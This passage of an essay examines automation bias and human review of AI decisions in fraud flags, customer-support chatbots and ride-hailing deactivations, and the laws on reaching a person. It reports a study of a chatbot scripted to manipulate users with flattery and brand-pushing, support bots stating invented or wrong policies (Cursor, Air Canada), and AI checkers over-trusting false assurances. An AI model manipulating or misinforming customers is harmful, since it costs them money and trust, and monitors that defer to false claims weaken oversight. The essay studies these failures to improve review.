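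The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also had a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list didn't help, as freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, against 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be productive.

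After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports their existing beliefs. Someone who finds that three of the model's supporting claims are true may conclude that its answer is also true. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. The best two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, though the worst two scored 50% and 58%.

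A proper account review takes 12 minutes, but an employee who already knows that the model has recommended suspending the seller may spend that time finding reasons to agree.

### Warnings and training

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. The chatbot followed a script that included manipulation, such as flattery or pushing a particular brand. For some participants, a separate AI system monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected this. With the warnings, people followed 53.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them toward, compared with 71.7% without them. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce the share they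 followed.

Each version had only about 30 participants, so the ranking could change in a larger study. Timing may explain the difference, since people don't have to remember a warning that arrives with the bad advice. But warnings lose their effect with repetition, and changing their appearance only slows this down. If the marketplace printed "the model may be wrong" on all 1,000 flags, employees would soon stop reading it. They would learn more from a warning on only the 30 flags that rest on a faulty courier feed.

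General training about bias has not worked well. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which making clinicians stop and think at the moment of decision worked better than teaching them about their biases. In forensic mental health, *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) notes that most studies examine the effects of bias and few describe an effective way to reduce it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies of emotional manipulation with 7,286 participants. Training helped people recognise the technique, but they got better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

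Training with the model's real errors is more specific. A new reviewer might study 20 sellers whom the model wrongly flagged after they moved abroad, along with 20 fraudsters who pretended to have moved. He could learn which records separate the two groups, such as a change of address made weeks before the first foreign login. The course must include fraudsters because studying only wrong flags would teach him to clear everyone. None of the experiments above tests this kind of training, and the company would have to update it whenever the model changed.

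### Accountability for accuracy

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that what looks like excessive trust in a machine may be an attempt to avoid responsibility for the outcome. Holding reviewers accountable could correct this by giving them a reason to care whether the decision is right.

Recchia and colleagues paid the last 39 of their freelancers $15 for every correct answer, on top of $17.50 per question. Like the earlier participants, they grew more confident in the model's wrong answers as they did their research, and they were right about as often, around 75% of the time. The bonus in the emissions experiment made no difference either. People may have been trying hard already and lacked the knowledge to do better, in which case a stronger incentive would help little.

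Having to justify a decision to someone who has read the file might work better than a bonus, because it makes reviewers look for reasons before they decide. This review takes a manager's time, and the manager must examine confirmed suspensions as well as cleared accounts.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can help if the two make different mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier example, who was slow to clear accounts, cleared 50 of the 100 honest sellers and 15 of the 900 fraudsters, making 65 errors. Suppose a colleague with the same error rates reads every file separately, and their mistakes are independent. If either of them can clear an account, they will clear 75 honest sellers and about 30 fraudsters, making 55 errors. If both must agree, they will clear 25 honest sellers and almost no fraudsters, making about 75 errors, more than one reviewer alone.

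It is hard to make two reviews independent. If both reviewers read a summary that omits the seller's message about Spain, the second will probably make the same mistake as the first. The second reviewer may also defer to a colleague's verdict as readily as to a machine's, so he shouldn't see it before he decides. Reading every flag twice also takes 400 hours a day, at 12 minutes a case.

A company might save time by sending a second reviewer only the cases in which the first overruled the model, which here would be 65 files a day, or 13 hours of work. But the second reviewer could then catch only fraudsters whom the first had cleared. The second reviewer would never see the 50 honest sellers whose suspensions the first confirmed, and those are the cases in which automation bias causes harm. Adding a random sample of confirmed suspensions would include some of them.

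### A second AI system as checker

A second AI system can read every file in full without getting tired, and it might find the message about Spain that the first one left out. In the chatbot experiment, warnings from such a system helped.

Results from real clinics are more mixed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a system that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics on their patient records in 2024. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's initial notes was completely gone from the final version. But in 115 visits the system made an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes. The study had no comparison group, and these counts don't show how serious each risk was. Still, the clinicians let through many of the system's errors even though they could compare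 its advice with their own notes.

A checking system can also rely too much on the tool it is meant to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code, using notes from an automated code-analysis program. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safeguard as present (a false assurance) or an existing one as missing (a false alarm). False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because models tended to look for the safeguard and find it. The pattern held in a replication with seven more models.

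Telling the models to be suspicious of the notes didn't reliably help. One instruction that had worked well failed on new code. Having the model check each claim against the code in a separate step, then showing it which claims had failed, worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been chance. Everett and colleagues saw related behaviour in their medical system, which seemed to draw on the physician's answer despite instructions to analyse the case independently first.

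A similar risk could arise with a seller's file, although it differs from code. If the fraud model's summary includes "no relevant contact with customer support", a second system may treat this as true and never search the messages. It would be safer to give the second system the original records without the score or summary, and have it test each of the first system's claims separately. Two systems with similar training may still miss the same problems. The employee should also see what the second system found, with links, rather than a green tick to show agreement, which would be one more assurance for him to trust.

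### One account case, in order

For the seller with the new laptop, the foreign login and the 91% score, the marketplace could arrange the review like this:

1. The employee sees the rule, which asks whether someone else controls the account or the seller is deceiving buyers. It lists facts that would count against her and facts that would count in her favour.
2. He reads the evidence, with messages, deliveries, payments and logins in the same order for every seller. The software highlights nothing and hides the score.
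3. He records which way the evidence points, how strongly, and which record mattered most.
4. The software shows the recommendation, the score, how often such flags are wrong, and the model's reasons as questions with links.
5. He decides, and notes whether the recommendation changed his mind and why.

The rule comes first so that the reviewer knows what to look for. In the emissions experiment, people missed most of the errors that they could find only by applying the reporting rules.

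The employee reads the messages and learns that the seller was moving to Spain, which fits the foreign login. Her deliveries had gone smoothly for three years. He judges this evidence 20 times more likely if she is honest than if she is a fraudster. He then sees in the recommendation that her password was reset an hour before she changed her bank account, which he had missed. He opens the record and finds that the reset code went to her usual phone number.

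He shouldn't ignore the flag at this point. Nine in ten flags are right, so the odds that she is honest are 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. That figure is too high if he has counted evidence that the model already used in her favour, such as her delivery history, so the software should show him which records went into the score. A 31% chance of theft is too high to release her whole balance, so he phones the number she has used for years. She answers, confirms the move and correctly names the new bank, and he clears the account.

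Hiding the recommendation does little if the queue contains only flagged accounts, because the employee knows that the model flagged the seller before he opens her file. Recchia and colleagues warn that a reviewer who can guess the machine's answer is already leaning towards it. The company could mix in accounts that the model didn't flag, but adding 100 a day would still leave 91% of the queue flagged. An even split would mean adding 1,000 files and 200 hours of work a day.

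The full procedure therefore makes most sense for the 200 flags with the lowest scores, where wrong flags are most common and reviewers have 12 minutes for each. This seller's flag, scored at 91%, might not be among them. The marketplace could add any case where the seller has written to customer support in the past month, because the message may contain an explanation that wasn't factored into the score.

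## Customer support: answers, refunds and the right to reach a person

A careful review of a fraud flag takes at least 12 minutes, while a support agent often decides within seconds whether to send an AI-drafted reply. Most support messages are too minor to need much more time. A company therefore has to choose which answers a person should check before the customer reads them, and what a customer can do about answers that weren't checked.

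### Who sees the answer first

In the earlier example, an AI reply promises a refund within 90 days instead of 30. A customer might receive that reply when she asks an online shop whether she can return a coat after 40 days.

If the AI only drafts replies and an agent sends them, the agent can, at least in principle, review every reply and correct any mistake before the customer sees it.

Many companies instead let a chatbot answer customers directly and bring in a person when it fails. The agent who takes over can correct what the chatbot wrote, but can't undo what the customer has already done because of it. The agent also sees only the conversations that visibly went wrong. The customer with the coat has the answer she wanted, so she won't ask for a person, and the software will probably count her question as solved.

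Some systems also act on requests, for example by paying refunds, changing delivery addresses or closing accounts. Any review then happens after the action. A shop can write off a mistaken refund, but it can't recall a parcel already delivered to a thief. Refusing a request also counts as an action, because it closes the customer's claim.

One company can use all three arrangements, depending on the request. The shop might let the AI answer questions about delivery times by itself but have a human agent send every reply about a disputed refund.

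### How agents use AI drafts

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Their employer, a large software company, introduced an AI tool in stages, mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. The tool ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore, except on topics where it had too little training data. Agents on the same team got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the tool with those still waiting. Managers chose the order, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

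Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. With the tool, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Agents with over a year's experience gained nothing from the tool. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction barely changed on average, but both fell slightly among the most skilled agents.

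On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions, either copying them or typing something very similar. They weren't accepting suggestions automatically, but the study didn't measure whether individual suggestions were correct, so it can't show whether agents rejected the right ones. Agents followed more suggestions over time. This included the most skilled agents, even though the quality of their work had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them may have stopped trying to write a better answer when an adequate one was already on the screen.

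Agents don't seem to have become helpless without the tool. During outages, they still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. These estimates are noisy because outages were rare.

A newer experiment comes closer to showing whether agents can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of them an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with the assistant identified problems 8% faster, finished chats about 1% faster and got slightly better ratings. But their customers were as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days, which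 happened after 38% of all chats. A company that looked only at speed and ratings would think the assistant had improved its support, although agents hadn't solved any more problems with it.

Ni and colleagues also compared the problem type in each suggestion with the type the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that didn't. If every mismatch were an error, agents would have rejected 81% of the wrong suggestions and 77% of the right ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.13, compared with 2.12 for the invented fraud reviewer. This probably understates how well agents spotted errors, because the researchers matched problems by keyword and counted many vague but harmless suggestions as mismatches. Still, agents decided in about six to eight seconds, which is hardly enough time to look up an order or a policy.

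Alibaba later asked agents when they tended to follow the assistant, and two thirds chose busy periods. But the experiment's records show that agents used fewer suggestions when they had more chats open, so self-reports may be as unreliable here as they were for the pilots in the simulator.

The agents with the best ratings before the experiment did worse with the assistant. Their average rating fell by 0.28 on a five-point scale, and slightly more of their customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. The agents are unlikely to have trusted it blindly, because they used fewer suggestions than most of their colleagues. It may be sensible to let the best agents switch such a tool off.

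Both tools are old for this field. Current models would presumably make fewer mistakes, though human agents might then catch a smaller share of them. Neither study covers AI that answers customers without a human agent.

### A fare refund and an invented login rule

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid more than C$1,600 for two flights, then applied for a partial refund within a week of booking the first, but Air Canada refused.

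Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares.

Air Canada didn't explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the right kind of review depends on that. If the chatbot used stock answers, someone who knew the fare rules could have protected every later customer by spending a few minutes checking this one before it went live. If it wrote each reply afresh, an agent would have had to compare each one with the linked page. If this takes a minute and an agent costs C$30 an hour, each check costs 50 cents, so checking pays for itself if it prevents one C$650 mistake in every 1,300 messages.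 An eight-second check, like those at Taobao, would cost about seven cents but give the agent barely enough time to open the page.

In 2025, Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, began logging users out when they switched between computers. Users who contacted support got an email from "Sam", which described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy, Fortune reported. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. Several users announced they were cancelling. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the answer on Reddit about three hours after a user posted it there. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that a co-founder apologised and blamed an AI hallucination (the model had made up the policy) and a bug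 in how the software managed logins.

A human agent would have found Sam's email harder to check than the Air Canada reply, because no page contradicted it. The agent could only have noticed that no page supported it. The invented policy also explained what customers were seeing, so the agent might have assumed that it was a real change nobody had mentioned. To catch the error, the agent would have needed a rule against stating any policy they couldn't find in writing, and a colleague to ask.

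Asking might take ten minutes of the agent's time, or C$5 at the same wage, plus the colleague's time. But the company would pay this only once, because the same answer would serve every other customer with the problem. The company could also have found the bug without reading any drafts, by noticing that several people had reported the same fault.

Requiring the AI to link to a source helps a reviewer find the rule, but the reviewer still has to check the reply against it. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its reply.

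### Reaching someone who can decide

Moffatt did reach people at Air Canada. On the day of the first booking, an employee said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could apply for that fare after travelling. The chatbot had already answered that question, so Moffatt had no obvious reason to ask it again.

Three months later, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Another employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed to the linked page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund. It is unclear from the decision whether this employee could approve one, but someone who had that power could have ended the dispute a year before the tribunal did.

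The customer with the coat might have a similar experience. She asks for a person and gets one within two minutes. The agent reads the chat, agrees that the shop promised her 90 days and apologises. But his software blocks refunds after 30 days, and he cannot reopen the claim the chatbot closed or pass it to a supervisor, so reaching him has not improved her chance of getting the money.

To help her, the agent needs to see the original conversation, reopen the claim, and either pay the refund or send the case to someone who can. The shop could let agents spend up to C$200 per case without approval. It would lose some money to customers who invent promises, though agents can check the chat log to see what was promised.

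The Taobao experiment also suggests that agents' authority matters. The assistant didn't change what agents could offer, and they often needed approval from the seller or another system for a solution. Ni and colleagues think this helps explain why faster, better-liked service didn't reduce the number of customers who came back for more help.

### Laws on reaching a person

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as loans, insurance and investments. It lets consumers request human intervention when a company deals with them through a fully automated tool such as a chatbot. Member states had until 19 December 2025 to adopt national rules, which were to apply from 19 June 2026.

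The right to reach a person is strongest before the customer signs a contract. According to a European Parliament summary, she should always be able to reach one at that stage, free of charge, during the company's business hours. After signing, she can ask for a person only in justified cases and if doing so places no undue burden on the company. The Council of the EU also mentions the "justified cases" condition in its account of the final agreement.

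The right is part of a rule on explaining contracts, which limits how much it helps in a dispute. For example, a borrower can ask a bank employee what it would cost to repay early. If the bank's chatbot later refuses to refund a fee, she may have a justified reason to speak to a person, but a right to an explanation doesn't clearly entitle her to speak to someone who can refund it. Some services, including mortgages, have their own EU rules on explanations, which apply instead.

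In August 2024, the White House announced that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would begin writing a broader rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. Elliott (2026), a consumer advocate, reports in the column *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that the Bureau never proposed the rule.

Several states have rules for particular kinds of decision. Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, will let people request a human review after an automated system makes a consequential decision against them. The reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the result. California already bars health plans from denying care based solely on an algorithm, and Utah has passed a similar law. Starting in 2027, a Georgia law will require a person to review and approve every refusal of prior authorisation for treatment.

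From 2027, California will also require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions on significant matters. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. Elliott complains that this makes human review a loophole for companies instead of a right for customers. That seems a little unfair, since a customer who wins her appeal benefits whatever the company's reason for offering it. But she can't insist on an appeal if the company offers the opt-out instead.

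In practice, the EU rule gives customers access to a person who may only be able to explain a decision, while Colorado's law provides for one who can make it. Neither covers most support problems, because the EU rule applies only to financial services and, as Elliott notes, the American laws apply to matters such as credit, housing, employment, insurance and health care. A shopper in a dispute over a coat, for example, usually has no right under either to speak to a person.

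### The companies' case and the consumers' case

Elliott argues that anyone who wants to talk to a person should be able to. He describes Amy Pollick, who contacted PayPal after hackers took the $125 in her account. An AI assistant told her that it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. When she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer, and this happened four times. The state laws on consequential decisions wouldn't have helped her, because the decisions they list don't include ones about hacked accounts.

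Companies can reply that chatbots are fast, cheap and always available, which is a serious argument given the scale of support work. Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats in early 2024 and, judging by the size of the experiment, had roughly 38,000 official agents, even though a chatbot handled customers first. Agents are also hard to keep. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% leave each year and that each departure costs an American company $10,000 to $20,000. A customer tracking a parcel at 3 a.m. will probably prefer an instant answer to waiting until 9 a.m. for a person.

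Letting every customer talk to a person on request could also hurt the customers who need one most. Suppose a shop's agents can handle 1,000 conversations a day, and 900 customers have problems that only a person can solve. If another 600 ask for a person to track their parcels, 500 people will wait until the next day, including some who are locked out of their accounts.

But speed does little for someone whose problem the chatbot can't solve. Pollick could get an answer at any hour, but none of the answers helped. The company also saves money when a customer gives up, so it shouldn't be the only judge of when its chatbot has failed. A narrower right would meet much of the companies' objection, because people tracking parcels, for example, would still use the chatbot. Customers could insist on a person after a refusal, a security problem or a failure by the chatbot to help, and that person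 would have to be able to decide the case.

### Which requests need review first

Whether a person should check an answer or action in advance depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of that harm the company could undo later. Prior review is worth its cost when

p × c × H > k,

where p is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, H is the harm that a later correction wouldn't repair, and k is the cost of one review, including the delay. This leaves out the correct answers that reviewers spoil, so it somewhat flatters review.

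Suppose each check costs 50 cents, as in the Air Canada example, 2% of replies are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. Review is then worth the money if a typical mistake does more than C$50 of lasting harm. If only 0.2% of replies are wrong, the threshold rises to C$500, or higher if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Moffatt's loss would exceed C$500, but most questions to an airline involve far less.

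A shop with a 2% error rate might sort its requests like this:

| Request | Lasting harm from a mistake | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | Almost none | Spot checks |
| AI approves a C$20 refund | Shop loses C$20 | Spot checks and a daily limit |
| AI refuses a C$20 refund | Customer may lose C$20 | An agent who can pay, on request |
| AI refuses a C$400 refund | Customer may lose C$400 | An agent before the refusal |
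| Does the warranty cover this? | Whatever she spends because of the answer | An expert approves standard wording; an agent checks any other answer |
| Change the email address on an account | A thief may take over the account | An agent, after contacting the old address |

A company that counted only its own money would probably arrange refunds the other way round, with people approving large payments and software refusing claims. A refund paid by mistake shows up in its accounts, but when it wrongly refuses one, it keeps the money at the expense of a customer who may never complain. H therefore has to include the customer's losses, or no refusals will be reviewed under the formula.

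The daily limit on small refunds exists because software can repeat one mistake very quickly. Spending 50 cents to review each C$20 refund isn't worthwhile if only one in 1,000 is wrong. But if customers discover a phrase that always produces a refund, 2,000 of them could cost the shop C$40,000 overnight. A limit of C$2,000 a day would stop the payments after 100 refunds and give an agent a reason to look.

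Sometimes the company can make an action reversible instead of reviewing it. If it waits 30 days before deleting an account and emails the owner at once, a mistaken deletion does little harm, and nobody has to check each request. This doesn't work when the delay itself hurts the customer. For a hacked payment account like Pollick's, the software could block outgoing payments immediately, since an agent can lift the block later. It could also send the case straight to someone who can refund the missing money.

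## Account suspensions and appeals

If software wrongly blocks a payment account, an agent can lift the block later, but only if someone reviews the case. The owner of a suspended account usually has to appeal to get that review. There may have been no human review before the appeal, and sometimes there is none afterwards.

### From the signal to the second decision

The suspension of the marketplace seller could take six steps:

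1. **Signal.** She logs in from abroad, changes her bank account and asks for her balance. Software records this and no person sees it.
2. **Score.** The model puts the chance of fraud at 91%. People chose the model and the threshold earlier, but nobody has assessed this seller.
3. **Action.** The software suspends her, or recommends suspension to an employee. The employee may study the file or only click.
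4. **Notice.** She gets an email written from a template or by a language model. If no employee reads it, nobody checks that the reason it gives is the reason for the flag.
5. **Appeal.** She fills in a form. Software may sort the forms and close those that seem to add nothing new.
6. **Second decision.** Another employee reopens the file, or the software assesses it again.

A company can truthfully say that people review its suspensions if someone takes part at the third or sixth step, even if the other steps are automated. The sixth step matters most to a seller whom the software suspended on its own. If the same model reviews the same records again, it will almost certainly reach the same result, so her appeal will take a week and have almost no chance of succeeding.

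### Uber's two reviewers

A dispute between Uber and four drivers in Britain and Portugal was mainly about how much a person has to do at the third step. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and told each of them that the decision was final. Only one of the four notices described what the driver had supposedly done.

*Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how Uber said it decided to deactivate drivers. Software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's output. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which summarises the first ruling, says the two had to agree. In that ruling, an Amsterdam court accepted that the deactivations were human decisions because of the employees' role. It ordered Uber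 only to show two of the drivers the personal data behind its accusations.

In another Amsterdam ruling a month later, the court reached the opposite conclusion about a different group of drivers. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that the court treated their dismissals as solely automated and gave Uber a week to reactivate the accounts. But this was a default judgment, given because Uber didn't appear, so the court hadn't heard Uber's side.

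The four drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the first ruling for three of them. The barrister Turner (2023) quotes its finding that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. Uber also hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The employees worked in Kraków, far from the drivers. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which employees spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

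The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The court never established what the employees in Kraków did with the three files, and they may have read them carefully. The drivers had to show that the decisions were solely automated. But *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* (Zwenne, 2024) explains that Uber had a heavier duty than usual to substantiate its denial, because it held most of the information. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs records of what they did in each case, and a protocol describing what they should have done is not enough. Uber's requirement that two employees agree was not enough either.

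The interview was the only step at which a driver could give the reviewers information that the software didn't have, although an interview can also be a formality, and this one doesn't prove that the driver had committed fraud. The interview also counted against the fourth driver's request for an explanation, which the court rejected because it held that the right to one covers only solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020.

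Uber said after the ruling that its process included meaningful human review, that the lower court had recognised this, and that the case concerned a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

### Ola's fraud score

The Court of Appeal decided a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. The three drivers involved wanted to know how Ola used their data, including a "fraud probability score" it used internally to mark each driver as suspicious or not. Ola hadn't deactivated their accounts.

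In 2021, an Amsterdam court considered Ola's automated deductions from drivers' pay. When Ola's software classified a ride as invalid, it deducted money from the driver's pay without human involvement. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the court found these penalties significant enough to require an explanation and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision.

The appeal court took a similar view of the fraud score. According to Zwenne, it treated the score itself as the automated decision, rather than any later decision Ola based on it. Whether Ola took action against a driver depended on the score, and a bad score implied a serious accusation that could lead to a report to the transport regulator and the loss of a taxi licence. Eight months later, in the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way about credit scores.

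On this reasoning, the decision about the marketplace seller could come at the second step, before any employee has seen her file.

### Penalties and a fine

Both companies argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that people could use one to evade its fraud checks. The Court of Appeal held that these concerns couldn't justify withholding everything. The companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and roughly how much each had counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the decision.

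In October 2023 the district court found Uber's answer inadequate and ruled that the company owed €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, with more due for each further day of delay. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, says that Uber had given two of the drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the software's role. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

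In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in a case about other drivers, whose accounts Uber had suspended or deactivated between 2018 and 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m* reports that Uber temporarily suspended some drivers suspected of fraud, and that the regulator found software had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Uber says the suspensions were usually brief and denies ever automating a permanent deactivation. The fine also covered Uber's notices to the drivers, which the regulator found gave too little information, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. Uber has appealed.

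A foundation representing drivers has started a class action against Uber in the Netherlands. The claims in WIE International's summary of the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, concern automated pay and the allocation of rides, not suspensions.

### Reasons, complaints and outside dispute bodies

The Uber drivers had to use data protection law to find out why they had lost their accounts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, deals more directly with notices and appeals.

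Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to give reasons when it suspends an account because something the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. The user must receive the reasons by the day the suspension starts. The reasons must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term the user allegedly broke, whether the company used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. As far as reasonably possible, they must also be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively.

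Under Article 20, an online platform must give the user at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. If the complaint gives the platform enough reason to think the suspension was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20, but not from Article 17.

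"Supervision" requires less than having a person decide each complaint from scratch. Software can probably sort complaints, summarise them and propose an answer. But having one employee read 50 of 1,000 automated answers a day probably wouldn't satisfy the words "not solely", because software alone would have decided the other 950. If the courts read those words as they read Article 22 of the GDPR, merely clicking "reject" 1,000 times won't be enough either.

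Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act applies even if a person made the first decision, unlike the right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. But the Act doesn't require a different person to handle the complaint.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, without first complaining to the platform. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the user can still go to court. Someone who has lost access to photographs may be able to wait 90 days, but a seller who relies on her account for income may have gone out of business by then.

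The DSA doesn't cover every suspension. Its definition of an online platform generally excludes email services, and Articles 17 and 20 concern information that users provide, such as posts and listings. A seller suspended for listing a counterfeit handbag is clearly covered. If she were suspended over a login from abroad, the marketplace might argue that the rules don't apply because the login isn't information she provided. The wording leaves room for that argument, though it would be strange for her to have weaker rights when the reason for her suspension is harder to understand.

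### Suspending platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter about the initial decision to suspend an account. It covers people who work through an app, such as drivers and couriers, and its rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

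Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and let her discuss the decision with a contact person. If she asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written answer within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it promptly, or compensate her if it can't. It must also try to prevent a repeat, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

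The biggest practical change may concern temporary suspensions. Data protection law can allow software to freeze an account before a person reviews the case, as in the earlier bank example, but the directive makes no general exception for short suspensions. If someone steals a courier's password at 3 a.m., an employee may have to be on duty to suspend the account. The software might be able to demand a second proof of identity instead, although locking out everyone who fails the check comes close to suspending them.

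The directive won't help everyone in the cases above. British drivers won't benefit because Britain has left the EU, and selling goods through a marketplace isn't normally platform work. The penalties also have to come from national laws, and a platform can still assign the decision to an employee with 400 cases to finish. A court might then have to decide whether that employee made the decision or only confirmed it, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

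### The Oversight Board's first account case

Most people who lose a social media account don't work through the platform for a living, so they depend on the platform's own rules and, in the EU, the DSA. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions about posts. In 2026 the Board decided its first case about an account, at Meta's invitation.

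In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Oversight Board member McConnell describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had repeatedly threatened a female journalist with violence and posted anti-gay slurs. Meta removed the posts and gave the account "strikes", then permanently disabled it after the journalist contacted Meta's staff. The Board agreed with the decision to disable the account. The case was a poor test of wrongful suspension, because the user had plainly broken the rules.

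The Board was much more critical of how Meta handles accounts in general. Meta disables some accounts after one "egregious" violation and others after they collect enough "regular" or "severe" strikes. The Board found the line between "severe" and "egregious" unclear and often contradictory. It also objected that Instagram has no temporary suspensions for policy violations. The only temporary penalty is a ban on live broadcasts, with no intermediate penalty before permanent loss of the account.

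The Board wants platforms to notify users of each penalty when they impose it, name the rule and any options for appeal, and say whether AI played a part. Users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal. They should also be able to see their past violations and the progress of the appeal after losing the account, because locked-out users often can't open the page that explains why they are locked out. These are recommendations for good practice, and the Board doesn't yet have a mandate to take cases from users who have lost their accounts.

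### Reports of wrongful bans

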